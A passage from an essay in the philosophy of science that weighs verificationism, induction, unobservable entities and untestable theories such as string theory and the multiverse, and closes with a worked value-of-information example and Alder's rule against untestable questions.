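The second step follows from the definition of a limit, because the estimates are the observed frequencies, so it assumes nothing about nature. Reichenbach concluded that our predictions are wagers, and that science is the best wager we know how to make. He didn't think philosophers could justify the belief that this wager will succeed, but he was glad people hold it, since it leads them to act as they should anyway.

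This clever argument suits a practical policy because it recommends a way of acting without promising success. But it leaves a great deal unproved. The straight rule works in the long run, and nobody knows when the long run has arrived. Even after a million deaths, the observed frequency may still be far from the limit, so the rule gives no guarantee to someone deciding whether to eat the mushroom tonight.

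Other rules have the same long-run guarantee. Someone who always adds a thousand imaginary survivors to the real cases will estimate, after 1,000 real cases and 800 deaths, that the mushroom kills 40 per cent of those who eat it. After a million cases with the same death rate, his estimate will be 79.9 per cent, so he eventually gets the right answer. Reichenbach knew about such rules and argued that the straight rule carries the smallest risk. Briesen adds that the straight rule is simpler, and that the others succeed only because they gradually approach it. These are reasons to prefer the straight rule, but they don't prove that it is more accurate after a thousand cases, when people most need an accurate estimate.

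Briesen also points out that people can decline to predict. If they want to avoid false beliefs as well as gain true ones, in a world without limits they would do better to suspend judgement than to use induction. He answers that we have to make predictions to survive. That seems right about food and medicine, but it justifies induction only where people can't avoid acting on a prediction.

He considers the objection to the third step the most damaging. Even if the frequency of death had no limit, a soothsayer might correctly foresee whether each person who ate the mushroom would die. Reichenbach replied that in such a world the soothsayer's successes would have a limiting frequency, which anyone could discover by induction. This supports using induction to choose between methods of prediction, but not yet to predict the mushroom's effects. Gerhard Schurz has tried to close this gap with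 what he calls meta-induction, which compares the past success of all available methods and favours those that have predicted best. Briesen thinks this can work, but argues that the straight rule alone, applied to both events and methods, can also repair Reichenbach's argument.

A more modest objection, which matters just as much for the policy, is that Reichenbach's argument covers only estimating frequencies. Scientists also propose theories about things such as electrons and distant galaxies. We could prove that we should expect about 80 per cent of future mushroom eaters to die without learning how far to trust a theory of how the poison works.

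### Beyond the reach of any signal

Most well-tested theories have consequences that nobody can check. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines sending a photon, a particle of light, towards an empty region of space. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so there will be a moment after which nothing that happens to the photon can affect us. Even aliens who caught it couldn't travel fast enough to reach us with the news. Yudkowsky thinks it would be silly to believe that the photon vanishes at that moment, since its vanishing would violate the conservation of energy and most other laws of physics.

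He then replaces the photon with a spaceship of colonists who will settle too far away to ever send a message back. Whether the ship is worth launching for their sake depends on whether they will go on existing, which nobody who stays behind will ever find out. By the second rule of the policy, we should rely on their continued existence as much as we rely on the physics that implies it.

Yudkowsky presented such cases as a refutation of verificationism. In "No Logical Positivist I" he argued that if verificationism were true, it would be meaningless to say that the ship still exists, because whether it does makes no difference to any experiment. That is a good objection to someone who counts only the observations that we ourselves could make, but it is less fair to Ayer. The colonists can look around the ship, and Ayer said in 1946 that an observer's location is only a contingent fact. A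 commenter in the discussion *Seq Rerun No Logical Positivist I* also remarks that Ayer's version of positivism would not have made the sentence about the cake meaningless.

Ayer's criterion counts both "the ship still exists" and "the ship has vanished" as meaningful, since someone on the spot could tell which was true, but it doesn't help us choose between them. To choose, the policy relies on tests that physicists have carried out on other objects, much closer to us. In *The Fabric of Real Things*, Yudkowsky describes the ship's survival as "true, but not testable". He explains that we can still refer to the ship because we saw the shipyard that built it and have observed that objects don't spontaneously disappear.

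*This Territory Does Not Exist* defends a stricter verificationism against Yudkowsky. On this view, the photon doesn't vanish, but it is meaningless to say that it, or anything else, "really exists". Physics is a map for predicting experiences. The map may include the photon, but we have no reason to add that the map describes something real. Yudkowsky appeals to simplicity, but the essay argues that "these equations describe my expectations" is a simpler belief than "these equations describe the universe".

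This position may be consistent, but it gives little help to someone deciding whether to launch the ship. She wants to know whether there will be people on board to benefit, but her own future experiences will be the same either way. The essay admits that its view makes altruism hard to explain, even towards neighbours, because nobody else can observe their inner experiences. It suggests that everything will turn out as normal but doesn't explain how.

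### Why the simpler theory?

Yudkowsky distinguishes the "implied invisible" from the "additional invisible" so that his argument doesn't justify belief in just anything invisible. General laws that we already believe because of the evidence imply that the photon still exists. The claim that the Flying Spaghetti Monster ate it adds an event that those laws don't imply.

The distinction depends on how we choose the laws. Compare two theories:

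- Energy is conserved everywhere.
- Energy is conserved, except that objects vanish once they can no longer affect us.

No observation will ever favour one of these theories over the other, so they have passed the same tests, and the first rule of the policy gives us no reason to prefer either. Yudkowsky prefers the first because it is simpler, as measured by the length of the shortest message that would state it. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 bits, so a theory that takes 100 bits to state starts with a probability of roughly one in 2¹⁰⁰, and each further bit halves it. If the clause about vanishing takes 20 bits, it makes the theory about a million times less probable. Extra galaxies add no bits, because the same equations describe them all.

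So the policy needs another rule, which is to rely on the simplest of the theories that have passed the same tests. Without it, the second rule would also support "the Absolute is perfect" whenever someone added that sentence to a successful theory.

But it is hard to see how tests could support the new rule in this case. Even if simpler theories have usually done better in the past, every past success concerned something people could observe, so someone who believes that objects vanish beyond our reach would expect the same record. Yudkowsky may be right that his belief in the photon is only a consequence of his belief in the laws, but his preference for those laws still depends on simplicity, as he acknowledges when he calls them the simplest equations that fit the evidence.

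Yudkowsky also allows that we shouldn't flatly disbelieve in additional invisible entities, only leave them at whatever probability they had before any evidence. That probability can matter if the stakes are high enough. He imagines demons who will secretly torture an unimaginably large number of victims if you ever say the word "Niblick". Under the policy, you would ignore the demons, but someone who multiplies even a tiny probability by the number of victims may hesitate to say the word. Yudkowsky couldn't think of a realistic case in which ignoring such claims would be a mistake.

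### Believing only what a theory implies about observable things

Van Fraassen recommended more caution in *The Scientific Image* (1980). His view, constructive empiricism, holds that scientists aim for theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that everything they imply about observable things and events is true. Someone who accepts a theory believes that it is empirically adequate and commits to using it in research and explanation, but need not believe its claims about unobservable things. A physicist can work with the theory of electrons every day and suspend judgement about whether electrons exist.

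Van Fraassen called something observable if human beings could perceive it with their unaided senses from the right place. The moons of Jupiter count as observable because an astronaut who flew close enough would see them. An electron doesn't count, because all anyone sees is the trail of droplets it is supposed to leave in a cloud chamber.

Constructive empiricism gives an odd pair of answers to Yudkowsky's examples. Anyone near the spaceship could see it and its passengers, so a constructive empiricist who accepts current physics should believe that they still exist after our signals can no longer reach them. But he need not believe that the photon exists, even before it leaves the laboratory.

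Van Fraassen can point out that believing a theory is empirically adequate is always safer than believing it is true, because the second belief includes the first and adds to it. The extra belief also doesn't expose anyone to further tests. One can reply that we can't test the distant ship either, whereas physicists experiment on electrons all the time. If our evidence can justify belief in a ship that no one here will see again, it is not obvious why it can't justify belief in electrons.

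His voluntarism gives him an answer, since he can allow that belief in electrons is rational and maintain only that it isn't required. In most practical matters, the policy doesn't require a choice between believing and suspending judgement. An engineer who suspends judgement about electrons will design the same circuit as one who believes in them.

### Einstein's objection to Heisenberg

The physicist Werner Heisenberg once recommended a stricter rule, that a good theory should contain only observable quantities. In the spring of 1926 he lectured in Berlin on his new quantum mechanics, and Einstein invited him home to discuss it. *Actual Physics, Observation, and Quantum Theory* (Maudlin, 2025) reprints Heisenberg's later recollection of the conversation. Einstein asked why he refused to consider the orbits of electrons inside atoms. Heisenberg answered that physicists can observe the radiation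 that atoms emit, but not the orbits. He was surprised that Einstein objected to the rule, because Einstein had rejected absolute time on the ground that nobody can observe it. Einstein admitted that he might have reasoned like that, "but it is nonsense all the same".

Einstein's reason was that "it is the theory which decides what we can observe". When a physicist observes an atom, something in the atom affects a measuring device, and a long chain of further processes leads from the device to her mind. She has to assume laws about that whole chain before she can say what she has observed. So she can't first list the observable quantities and then build a theory out of them.

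Maudlin connects Heisenberg's rule with the verificationist theory of meaning, but notes that Heisenberg defended it as good scientific practice, not as a condition for making sense. Einstein's objection therefore applies to the rule even as a policy that makes no claims about meaning. Einstein conceded that it may be useful to keep in mind what one has actually observed when looking for a new theory, and Heisenberg's success suggests that this can be very useful.

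The policy of trusting tested theories is less restrictive than Heisenberg's, because it allows a theory to refer to anything as long as the theory passes tests. But Einstein thought that testing a theory takes more than logic. In a 1952 letter, he described physicists as deducing specific statements from their axioms and then comparing these with experience. He thought the comparison was a matter of intuition, though usually fairly secure. If he was right, Ayer could never have fully connected theories with observations by entailment.

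Maudlin thinks Einstein made this last step harder than necessary by taking the evidence to be private sense-experience. No physicist has ever deduced from a theory what an observer will experience. But physicists can deduce that, ignoring air resistance, a musket ball and a cannonball dropped together will land together, and anyone can watch whether they do. Maudlin therefore recommends describing the evidence as the behavior of ordinary-sized objects, which different people can check.

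Even then, a test rarely concerns one theory alone. Einstein acknowledged in 1949 that his presentation of relativity had treated clocks as a special kind of thing, although they consist of atoms like everything else. Nobody could yet deduce from basic physics how a clock would behave, so he stipulated it. As Maudlin explains, a correct prediction then supports both the theory and the stipulation, and a defender of the theory can blame an incorrect one on the clock. This is another case of holism, so the first rule can't score each theory separately. When we rely on relativity, we also rely on what physicists believe about their instruments. They can test some of those beliefs separately, for instance by calibrating clocks, but never all of them at once.

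### Ayer's requirement of 1973

By 1973 Ayer had accepted much of this. He divided our beliefs into a primary system and a secondary system, terms he took from Frank Ramsey. The primary system records facts, roughly by stating which observable properties occur at which places and times. The secondary system arranges and explains these facts. It covers possible as well as actual cases, and it may include terms with no direct connection to anything observable. Ayer admitted that our actual primary system was "itself the product of theory". The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that this undermined the division, since people can't describe the supposed data without concepts from the theory that is meant to explain them. Ayer granted the point about language, but still thought one could describe experience without assuming, for instance, that objects continue to exist when nobody perceives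 them.

The division left room for metaphysics in the secondary system. Ayer wrote that we may require a metaphysical theory to work as a secondary system, "at least to the extent of having some explanatory value", but he no longer asked which observations would verify each of its sentences.

This demand is much weaker than the one Ayer made in 1936, and weaker than the policy's. The theory that all red things share a universal, redness, meets it if the theory counts as an explanation, even though it predicts nothing. Van Fraassen would deny that it explains anything, and Ayer's phrase "explanatory value" is too vague to settle the matter. Someone who follows the policy can let metaphysicians call the theory an explanation and still decline to rely on it.

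Ayer's new requirement is not a form of verificationism, because it isn't a test of meaning. A theory that explains nothing fails the requirement, but it may be meaningful and just useless or false. Ayer still expected metaphysicians to help make sense of observable facts. Bradley could have accepted that as fair and tried to show that the Absolute does help.

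## Choosing which hard-to-test questions to work on

Relying on theories in proportion to the tests they have passed is sensible for an engineer, but it doesn't tell a researcher what to investigate. Researchers often work on an idea because nobody has tested it much, and if they all kept to the best-tested theories, no new theory could become well tested. *Scientific Promise* (Fischer, 2026) introduces the philosophical literature on this problem and traces the usual solution to the philosopher Larry Laudan. In 1977 Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means working on it, so people can pursue a theory they doubt. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren first suggested that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, most of the research supported acid as the cause, so other doctors had good reason not to accept the suggestion yet, but it was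 still worth testing.

A rule against relying on claims with no link to any test still allows people to work on them. How much the lack of a test should discourage a researcher depends on why there isn't one.

### Four kinds of untested question

- Some questions are open only because nobody has bothered to run the test. Is there lead in the tap water of this house?
- For others, we know what to look for but don't yet have the means. Does anything live in the ocean under the ice of Europa, one of Jupiter's moons?
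- For others again, nobody knows of a test. What language did the builders of Stonehenge speak? They left no writing, and it is hard to say what else would tell us.
- A few may be closed to every possible observation. Ayer thought this of Bradley's remark about the Absolute.

Someone who follows the policy will test the water if the answer is worth the price of the kit, and won't assume the water is safe before testing it. She won't rely on either answer about life on Europa, but she can help build a probe or work out what traces of life it should look for. She can only look for a way to test what language the builders of Stonehenge spoke, and she may never find one. She will spend no research money on the Absolute, because there is no experiment to run and no test to look for, but she may still read Bradley for pleasure.

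There is no known test for which language the builders of Stonehenge spoke, but the question isn't closed in Ayer's sense, that is, closed to every possible observation, because anyone there at the time could have heard them speak. A researcher who can't think of a test often can't tell whether no observation could ever settle her question or whether people today just don't know of a test.

This sorting also leaves out how much a question matters. Anyone patient enough could count the grains of sand in a bucket, but almost nobody has any use for the answer. Whether there is life on Europa is far harder to investigate and far more interesting. The policy can't rank these questions by importance, because it concerns whether people can get an answer, and importance depends on what they would do with the answer or why they want to know. Fischer reports a related point from the philosopher Will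 Fleisher, who holds that testability is a reason to work on a theory because it helps inquiry, but isn't evidence that the theory is true.

### Stars, atoms and the far side of the moon

People have been bad at judging which questions can never be answered. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who gave positivism its name, wrote that astronomers could determine the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the stars but would never, by any means, learn their chemical composition. He wrongly assumed that chemists would need a sample, which nobody would be able to collect from a star.

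In the 1810s Joseph Fraunhofer mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight without knowing what caused them. In 1859, two years after Comte's death, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen established that each element, when heated to a glowing gas, gives off light of its own colours. Kirchhoff explained that a cooler gas in front of a bright source absorbs the same colours, leaving dark lines. A pair of dark lines in sunlight matched sodium, which showed that the sun's atmosphere contained sodium. Within a few years astronomers were identifying elements in other stars.

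The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach made a subtler mistake about atoms. He thought that nobody could perceive them and that they were only a device for organising what we do perceive. Physicists could use the device, but he saw no reason to believe that atoms existed. In 1905 Einstein worked out how a tiny grain suspended in water should move if water consists of molecules that constantly knock against it. The grain should wander, and the average square of its displacement should grow in proportion to the time elapsed, at a rate that depends on how many molecules there are in a given quantity of matter. From 1908 the French physicist Jean Perrin tracked such grains under a microscope and calculated that number. His result agreed well with values physicists had obtained in quite different ways, such as from radioactivity. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who had been a prominent opponent of atomic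 theory, changed his mind, but Mach seems never to have been fully persuaded.

In both cases, people had made the crucial kind of observation long before they knew its use. Fraunhofer had seen the lines, and the botanist Robert Brown had described the wandering of small grains in 1827. They lacked a theory that connected the observation with the question. So someone who can't think of any observation that would bear on a question has learned rather little, because someone else may already have made one.

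Ayer and Schlick were right that people could, in principle, find out what was on the moon's far side. The Soviet probe Luna 3 photographed it in October 1959, twenty-three years after Ayer's book, and the pictures showed far fewer dark plains than there are on the side we see. Schlick thought that nobody would ever travel round the moon, but three Americans did so in 1968.

These stories are a biased sample, because people retell blunders like Comte's and rarely mention philosophers who were right to call a question hopeless. The stories also don't show that anyone in 1835 should have funded research into the composition of stars. Kirchhoff and Bunsen found a way to determine it through laboratory work on flames, which was worth doing anyway. When a question has no known test, the most useful work may be on a related question that people can already answer.

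Experts also make the opposite mistake. Many particle physicists thought that, without new particles at only slightly higher energies, the mass of the Higgs boson, discovered in 2012, would require an implausibly exact balance between unrelated quantities. According to Fischer, this argument encouraged physicists for decades to expect discoveries at current particle colliders. In more than ten years of searching after the Higgs discovery, physicists found no conclusive sign of these new particles.

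### Popper on ideas that grow into science

Popper's views fit this history better than Ayer's do. Popper used falsifiability to distinguish science from non-science, not meaningful statements from meaningless ones, so he could say that an untestable idea is meaningful and may become science later. His examples in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, include atomism and the motion of the earth. Greek philosophers argued for atoms more than two thousand years before Perrin, with no prospect of a test. Popper called such ideas metaphysical, but thought some had helped to order people's picture of the world and had eventually become precise enough to test.

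Popper was strict about testing hypotheses. *String Theory and General Methodology; a Reciprocal Evaluation* (Johansson and Matsubara, 2009) explains that he nevertheless thought scientists could use any means to come up with them, including metaphysical speculation. He also believed that Marxism had begun as a testable theory and became untestable when its defenders kept adjusting it to save it from failed predictions.

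None of this lets anyone predict which untestable ideas will become science, and most of them probably never will. Popper allows researchers to work on such an idea but leaves them to decide whether it is worth pursuing.

Falsifiability is also an awkward guide to research on life beyond Earth because, as with Hempel's unicorns, no search could prove that there is none. *Astrobiology and the Transformation of Scientific Epistemology* (2026) concludes that falsifiability can't be the only standard for whether such research is scientific. It discusses the recent dispute about phosphine, a gas that some researchers thought they had detected on Venus and took as a possible sign of life. Critics argued that the signal might come from sulphur dioxide, which researchers can check without having to show that Venus is lifeless. Even when nobody can refute a broad claim, researchers may be able to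 settle some narrower questions about it soon.

### String theory and the multiverse

Physicists have argued about these questions in string theory for decades. They describe gravity with general relativity and the other known forces with the Standard Model, but the two theories are inconsistent. String theorists try to unite them by treating every particle as a vibration of a tiny string. The mathematics requires six or seven dimensions of space beyond the familiar three, curled up too small to notice. Wolchover (2026) writes in *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?* that string theory is still the most popular candidate for a single theory of all matter and forces, fifty-eight years after it first appeared, although physicists will probably never detect the strings. According to Fischer, a collider built with present technology would have to be about ten million kilometres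 in size to reach the energies at which gravity matters to particles.

Ayer's criterion gives critics of string theory little support. Johansson and Matsubara consider the defence that a big enough accelerator could verify the theory in principle, and reply that a positivist would want an actual connection with observations. That may be true of the strictest early positivists, but Ayer counted a statement as verifiable even if checking it required a rocket that nobody had built. He could hardly have objected that the accelerator will never be built. The physicists' dispute is about whether to trust string theory and whether to spend careers on it.

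Ellis and Silk (2014), in *Defend the integrity of physics*, complained that some physicists had begun exempting elegant theories from experimental testing. They wanted to ask every theorist what evidence would persuade them to give up their theory. If there was none, they wrote, "it is not a scientific theory". They suggested that journals could move speculative work into other categories, such as mathematical cosmology, and that physics departments might reconsider how much of it to support. Quanta Magazine's *A Fight for the Soul of Science* points out that their standard would disqualify most of the leading theories of the previous forty years.

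One of their targets was the philosopher Richard Dawid. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, sets out three observations that he thinks can make a theory more credible before anyone has tested its predictions:

- Scientists have looked long and hard for an alternative and haven't found one.
- Earlier theories in the same field that met similar conditions usually turned out well.
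- The theory explains things that its inventors weren't trying to explain.

Dawid connects all three observations with the number of possible rival theories. If very many theories could account for the existing data, physicists would probably have found some of them, and it would be surprising if their theories kept succeeding or kept explaining things they weren't designed to explain. So each observation suggests that there are few rivals. The fewer there are, the more likely it is that the theory physicists have found will agree with whatever data they can collect in the relevant range. Dawid thinks that one such argument alone carries little weight and that two or three together can carry a good deal, but never enough to establish a theory. By his account, such arguments have not yet established a theory in any science.

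The physicist Carlo Rovelli works on loop quantum gravity, a rival to string theory. In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), he agrees that theorists have always used arguments like these to decide what to develop. But he says that any theory has no alternatives under the right assumptions, and that his own colleagues use their assumptions to call loop quantum gravity the only game in town. He also lists string theorists' failed predictions, including new particles at the Large Hadron Collider. These failures don't refute string theory, because it is so flexible, but they should lower people's confidence in it.

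Some of this disagreement is about the word "confirm." Dawid uses it as philosophers of probability do, for anything that makes a theory even slightly more probable, while most physicists use it for evidence strong enough to settle the matter. Dawid grants that his arguments never settle anything, so he and Rovelli differ mainly over how much weight to give them. Rovelli's point about assumptions is serious because Dawid's first observation is only as reliable as the search behind it, and people who share an assumption may all search in the same wrong place. Rovelli remarks that no sensible person would entrust her life to a prediction of string theory. The policy leads to the same conclusion, but it still allows people to spend their lives working on the theory.

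In *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, Dawid observes that string theorists now often defend their work as worth pursuing and say less about whether the theory is likely to be correct. He thinks they concede too much. He had argued in his 2017 paper that purely strategic reasons for working on a theory, such as its being the easiest to develop, are convincing only if the alternatives are about equally promising, so physicists eventually have to ask how likely the theory is to be correct.

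A few physicists have tried to give Ellis and Silk the kind of answer they asked for. *How to Falsify String Theory at a Collider* (Baumgart, Christeas and colleagues, 2024) describes a discovery that would rule out every version of string theory anyone has constructed. The Standard Model sorts particles into families by how they respond to the weak nuclear force, and the families in string theory tend to be small. No known version allows a new family of five or more with no other new particles alongside it. Searches at the Large Hadron Collider can already exclude the lighter families of this kind. Baumgart and colleagues conjecture that no undiscovered version allows such a family either, but they haven't proved it, so a string theorist could still appeal to an undiscovered version. Failing to find the family would hardly count in favour of string theory, because most rival theories don't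 predict it either. Still, the proposal makes it harder to class string theory simply as a theory with no known test.

The multiverse raises a slightly different problem. Some cosmologists think that space extends far beyond anything we can see and contains regions with different particles and forces. Light from these regions will never reach us. Carroll (2018), in *Beyond Falsifiability*, defends the idea as ordinary science and arranges theories by how testable they are:

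1. Nobody can even imagine a result that would conflict with the theory.
2. People can imagine a test but can never carry it out.
3. The laws of physics allow a test, but it is hopelessly impractical.
4. People can test some versions of the theory and not others.
5. People can carry out a test that would settle the matter.

Carroll thinks the important line falls between the first level and the rest. A theory compatible with every conceivable result has no factual content, whereas a theory on any other level might be true, however hard it is to find out. This is close to Ayer's line, although Carroll draws it for whole theories and isn't offering a general test of meaning. He puts the multiverse on the second level. But some versions belong on the fourth, because if other regions had collided with ours often enough, they would have left circular marks in the faint radiation remaining from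 the early universe. Cosmologists have looked for such marks and used the results to constrain those versions.

He also gives an example of indirect evidence. The cosmological constant measures the energy of empty space. Before 1998, physicists knew it was tiny compared with what their theories suggested, and many expected some unknown principle to make it exactly zero. In 1987 Steven Weinberg reasoned that if the constant varied from region to region, observers could exist only where it was small enough for galaxies to form, but nothing would make it exactly zero there. Observers should therefore expect a small value close to the limits then known. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is that the constant is small but not zero. The discovery was strong evidence against a value of exactly zero, and it made the remaining explanations,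 including the multiverse, more probable.

A measured value of exactly zero for the cosmological constant would have made the multiverse less attractive. Ellis and Silk therefore went too far when they objected that the multiverse could be used to explain any observed value, since every value would occur somewhere. But the discovery of a nonzero value also favoured any theory on which the constant is small for some other reason, so its support for the multiverse is modest. Carroll doesn't claim much more. He thinks that a century from now, physicists might still reasonably put the probability of a multiverse anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8.

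### What makes a theory worth pursuing

Even if both sides agree that string theory is untested and meaningful, they still need a way to decide how many people should work on it. Laudan proposed that it is always rational to pursue the approach that is currently solving problems fastest. This explains why chemists took up John Dalton's atomic theory in the early nineteenth century, even though an older theory of chemical attraction still explained more. Dalton's theory gave them many new weights and ratios to measure. But a new idea has no record of solving problems, so Laudan's rule can't explain why the first person should take it up. Fischer adds that the verdict depends on the period chosen, since particle physics looks stagnant if measured from 2012 but very successful if measured from 1900.

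The philosopher Jamie Shaw is more pessimistic. He argued in 2022 that where research has no practical deadline, as in most fundamental physics, we might as well treat all proposals as equally likely to succeed and choose by taste. He cites studies in which reviewers' scores for research proposals and papers predicted later success to some degree over periods of up to five years, but not over longer ones. Fischer answers that fundamental research has deadlines too. For example, if physicists stop building colliders for a generation, nobody will be left who knows how to run one. This is a good reply about deadlines, but it doesn't address the evidence that reviewers' scores fail to predict long-term success.

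Other philosophers go back to Charles Sanders Peirce, the nineteenth-century American pragmatist, who complained that hypotheses arrive in a flood while testing each one costs time, energy and money. On this approach, the worth of pursuing a project is what people can expect to learn from it minus what it costs. Fischer writes this as

PW(R) = EEG(R) − C(R)

where PW is the pursuitworthiness of project R, EEG its expected epistemic gain and C its cost. The expected gain is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. He doesn't suppose that anyone can fill in the numbers, since nobody knows how many dollars a new particle is worth or what all the possible outcomes are. But the formula settles the easy cases, such as two projects with equal prospects and unequal costs. It also makes people state what they hope to learn. In *Rationally warranted promise*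 (2025), he and Patrick Duerr insist that a judgement of this kind doesn't confirm the theory in question, even though early successes can be a good reason to go on with it.

Researchers don't have to believe a theory to work on it in this way, and the theory can have serious faults. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) discusses the view that working on such a theory can be justified if it might solve problems that nothing else can. Particle physicists have recently had to accept many faults in their theories. Fischer reports an argument that their demand for testable models has led them away from simple, general theories and towards narrow, complicated ones built to meet that demand. This is a real drawback of choosing questions by how easily they can be tested.

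### What an answer is worth

An invented example shows how testability and importance combine when a decision depends on the answer. A town is thinking of drilling for hot water to heat its houses. If it drills, it gains 100 units (of, say, £100,000 each) if there is hot rock below and loses 20 if there isn't. The probability of hot rock is 0.1.

If the town drills without finding out more, it can expect

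0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 20 = −8

so it does better not to drill, which gains and loses nothing. Now suppose that it could learn for certain, at no cost, whether the rock is hot. It would drill only if the answer was yes, and could expect

0.1 × 100 = 10

A certain answer is therefore worth 10 to the town, and it should never pay more than that for one.

In reality a geological survey costs 2 and may not produce an answer. If it doesn't, the town has learned nothing and leaves the ground alone. With a 30 per cent chance of an answer, the survey is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the town gains an average of 1 after paying for it. With a 10 per cent chance, the survey is worth 1, so the town loses an average of 1. The town breaks even when the chance of an answer is 20 per cent.

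A test can also be worth paying for if it provides only what Ayer called weak verification, evidence that changes how probable a claim is without making it certain. Drilling is worthwhile when the probability of hot rock is above one in six. Suppose a cheaper instrument gives a positive reading 80 per cent of the time when the rock is hot and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't. A positive reading raises the probability from 0.1 to about 0.31, which is enough to justify drilling, and a negative one lowers it to about 0.03. If the town drills only after a positive reading, it can expect to gain 0.08 × 100 − 0.18 × 20 = 4.4 before paying for the instrument.

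The figures of 100 and 20 depend on what the townspeople want, and the policy cannot supply them. If nobody wanted heating, the hot water and the answer would be worth nothing, and the survey would be as pointless as counting sand. The chance of getting an answer is a factual matter, but Comte was wrong about just this kind of thing. Here the decision depends on whether that chance is nearer 10 per cent or 30, and probably nobody can tell these apart for a question with no known test. When the calculation is this close, the town would be wise to look for a smaller, cheaper first step.

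### When no test can settle the question

Suppose the survey finds hot rock, but also that drilling would dry up a spring that a few families downstream have always used. The town can measure how much water the families would lose and what it would cost to replace. A pipe might solve the problem. But if no replacement would be as good, the town has to decide whether it is fair to take the spring from a few people so that many can have cheaper heating. Residents may agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether this is fair.

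No survey will settle the question, so the chance of an answer is zero and any money the town spent on a test would be wasted. The method gives no further help. But the town can't set the question aside as a physicist can set aside an unpromising theory, because leaving the ground alone is also a decision, and it leaves the other residents with their heating bills. The councillors can still argue, for instance by comparing the case with others on which they agree. They all have to vote, whether they think, like Ayer, that they are only expressing feelings or believe there is a right answer they might miss.

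The mathematician Mike Alder proposed a rule that would exclude such questions altogether. In his 2004 essay *Newton's Flaming Laser Sword*, he describes a scientist who is asked whether we have free will. The scientist asks what measurements or observations would settle the matter, and if the answer is "thinking deeply about it", he smiles pityingly and moves on. The weakest form of Alder's rule is that we should not dispute propositions unless precise logic or mathematics can show that they have observable consequences. The strongest form also requires a list of these consequences and a formal proof that they follow.

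Alder avoids the trouble Ayer had with his criterion, because he presents his own criterion as a rule of a game that scientists find satisfying and defends it by its results in physics and chemistry. But the rule is too strict even for physics, because people often discover what a theory implies by arguing about it for years. If Dalton's contemporaries had refused to discuss atoms until somebody produced a formal derivation, they would have waited a long time. The rule would also prevent string theorists from discussing string theory to find out what it predicts.

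The rule works even worse for the spring. Alder's own example is whether cats or rocks have rights. He says that Newtonians, his name for people who follow the rule, won't consider the question until someone defines "right" precisely, preferably in algebra. On ethics in general, he says they have little constructive to say, "so we shut up". A mathematician can stay silent, but an official who has to decide whether to license an experiment on cats can't. Alder himself doubted that life generally allows people to avoid opinions on matters they can't reduce to logic and observation, and he recommended using his sword "very cautiously".
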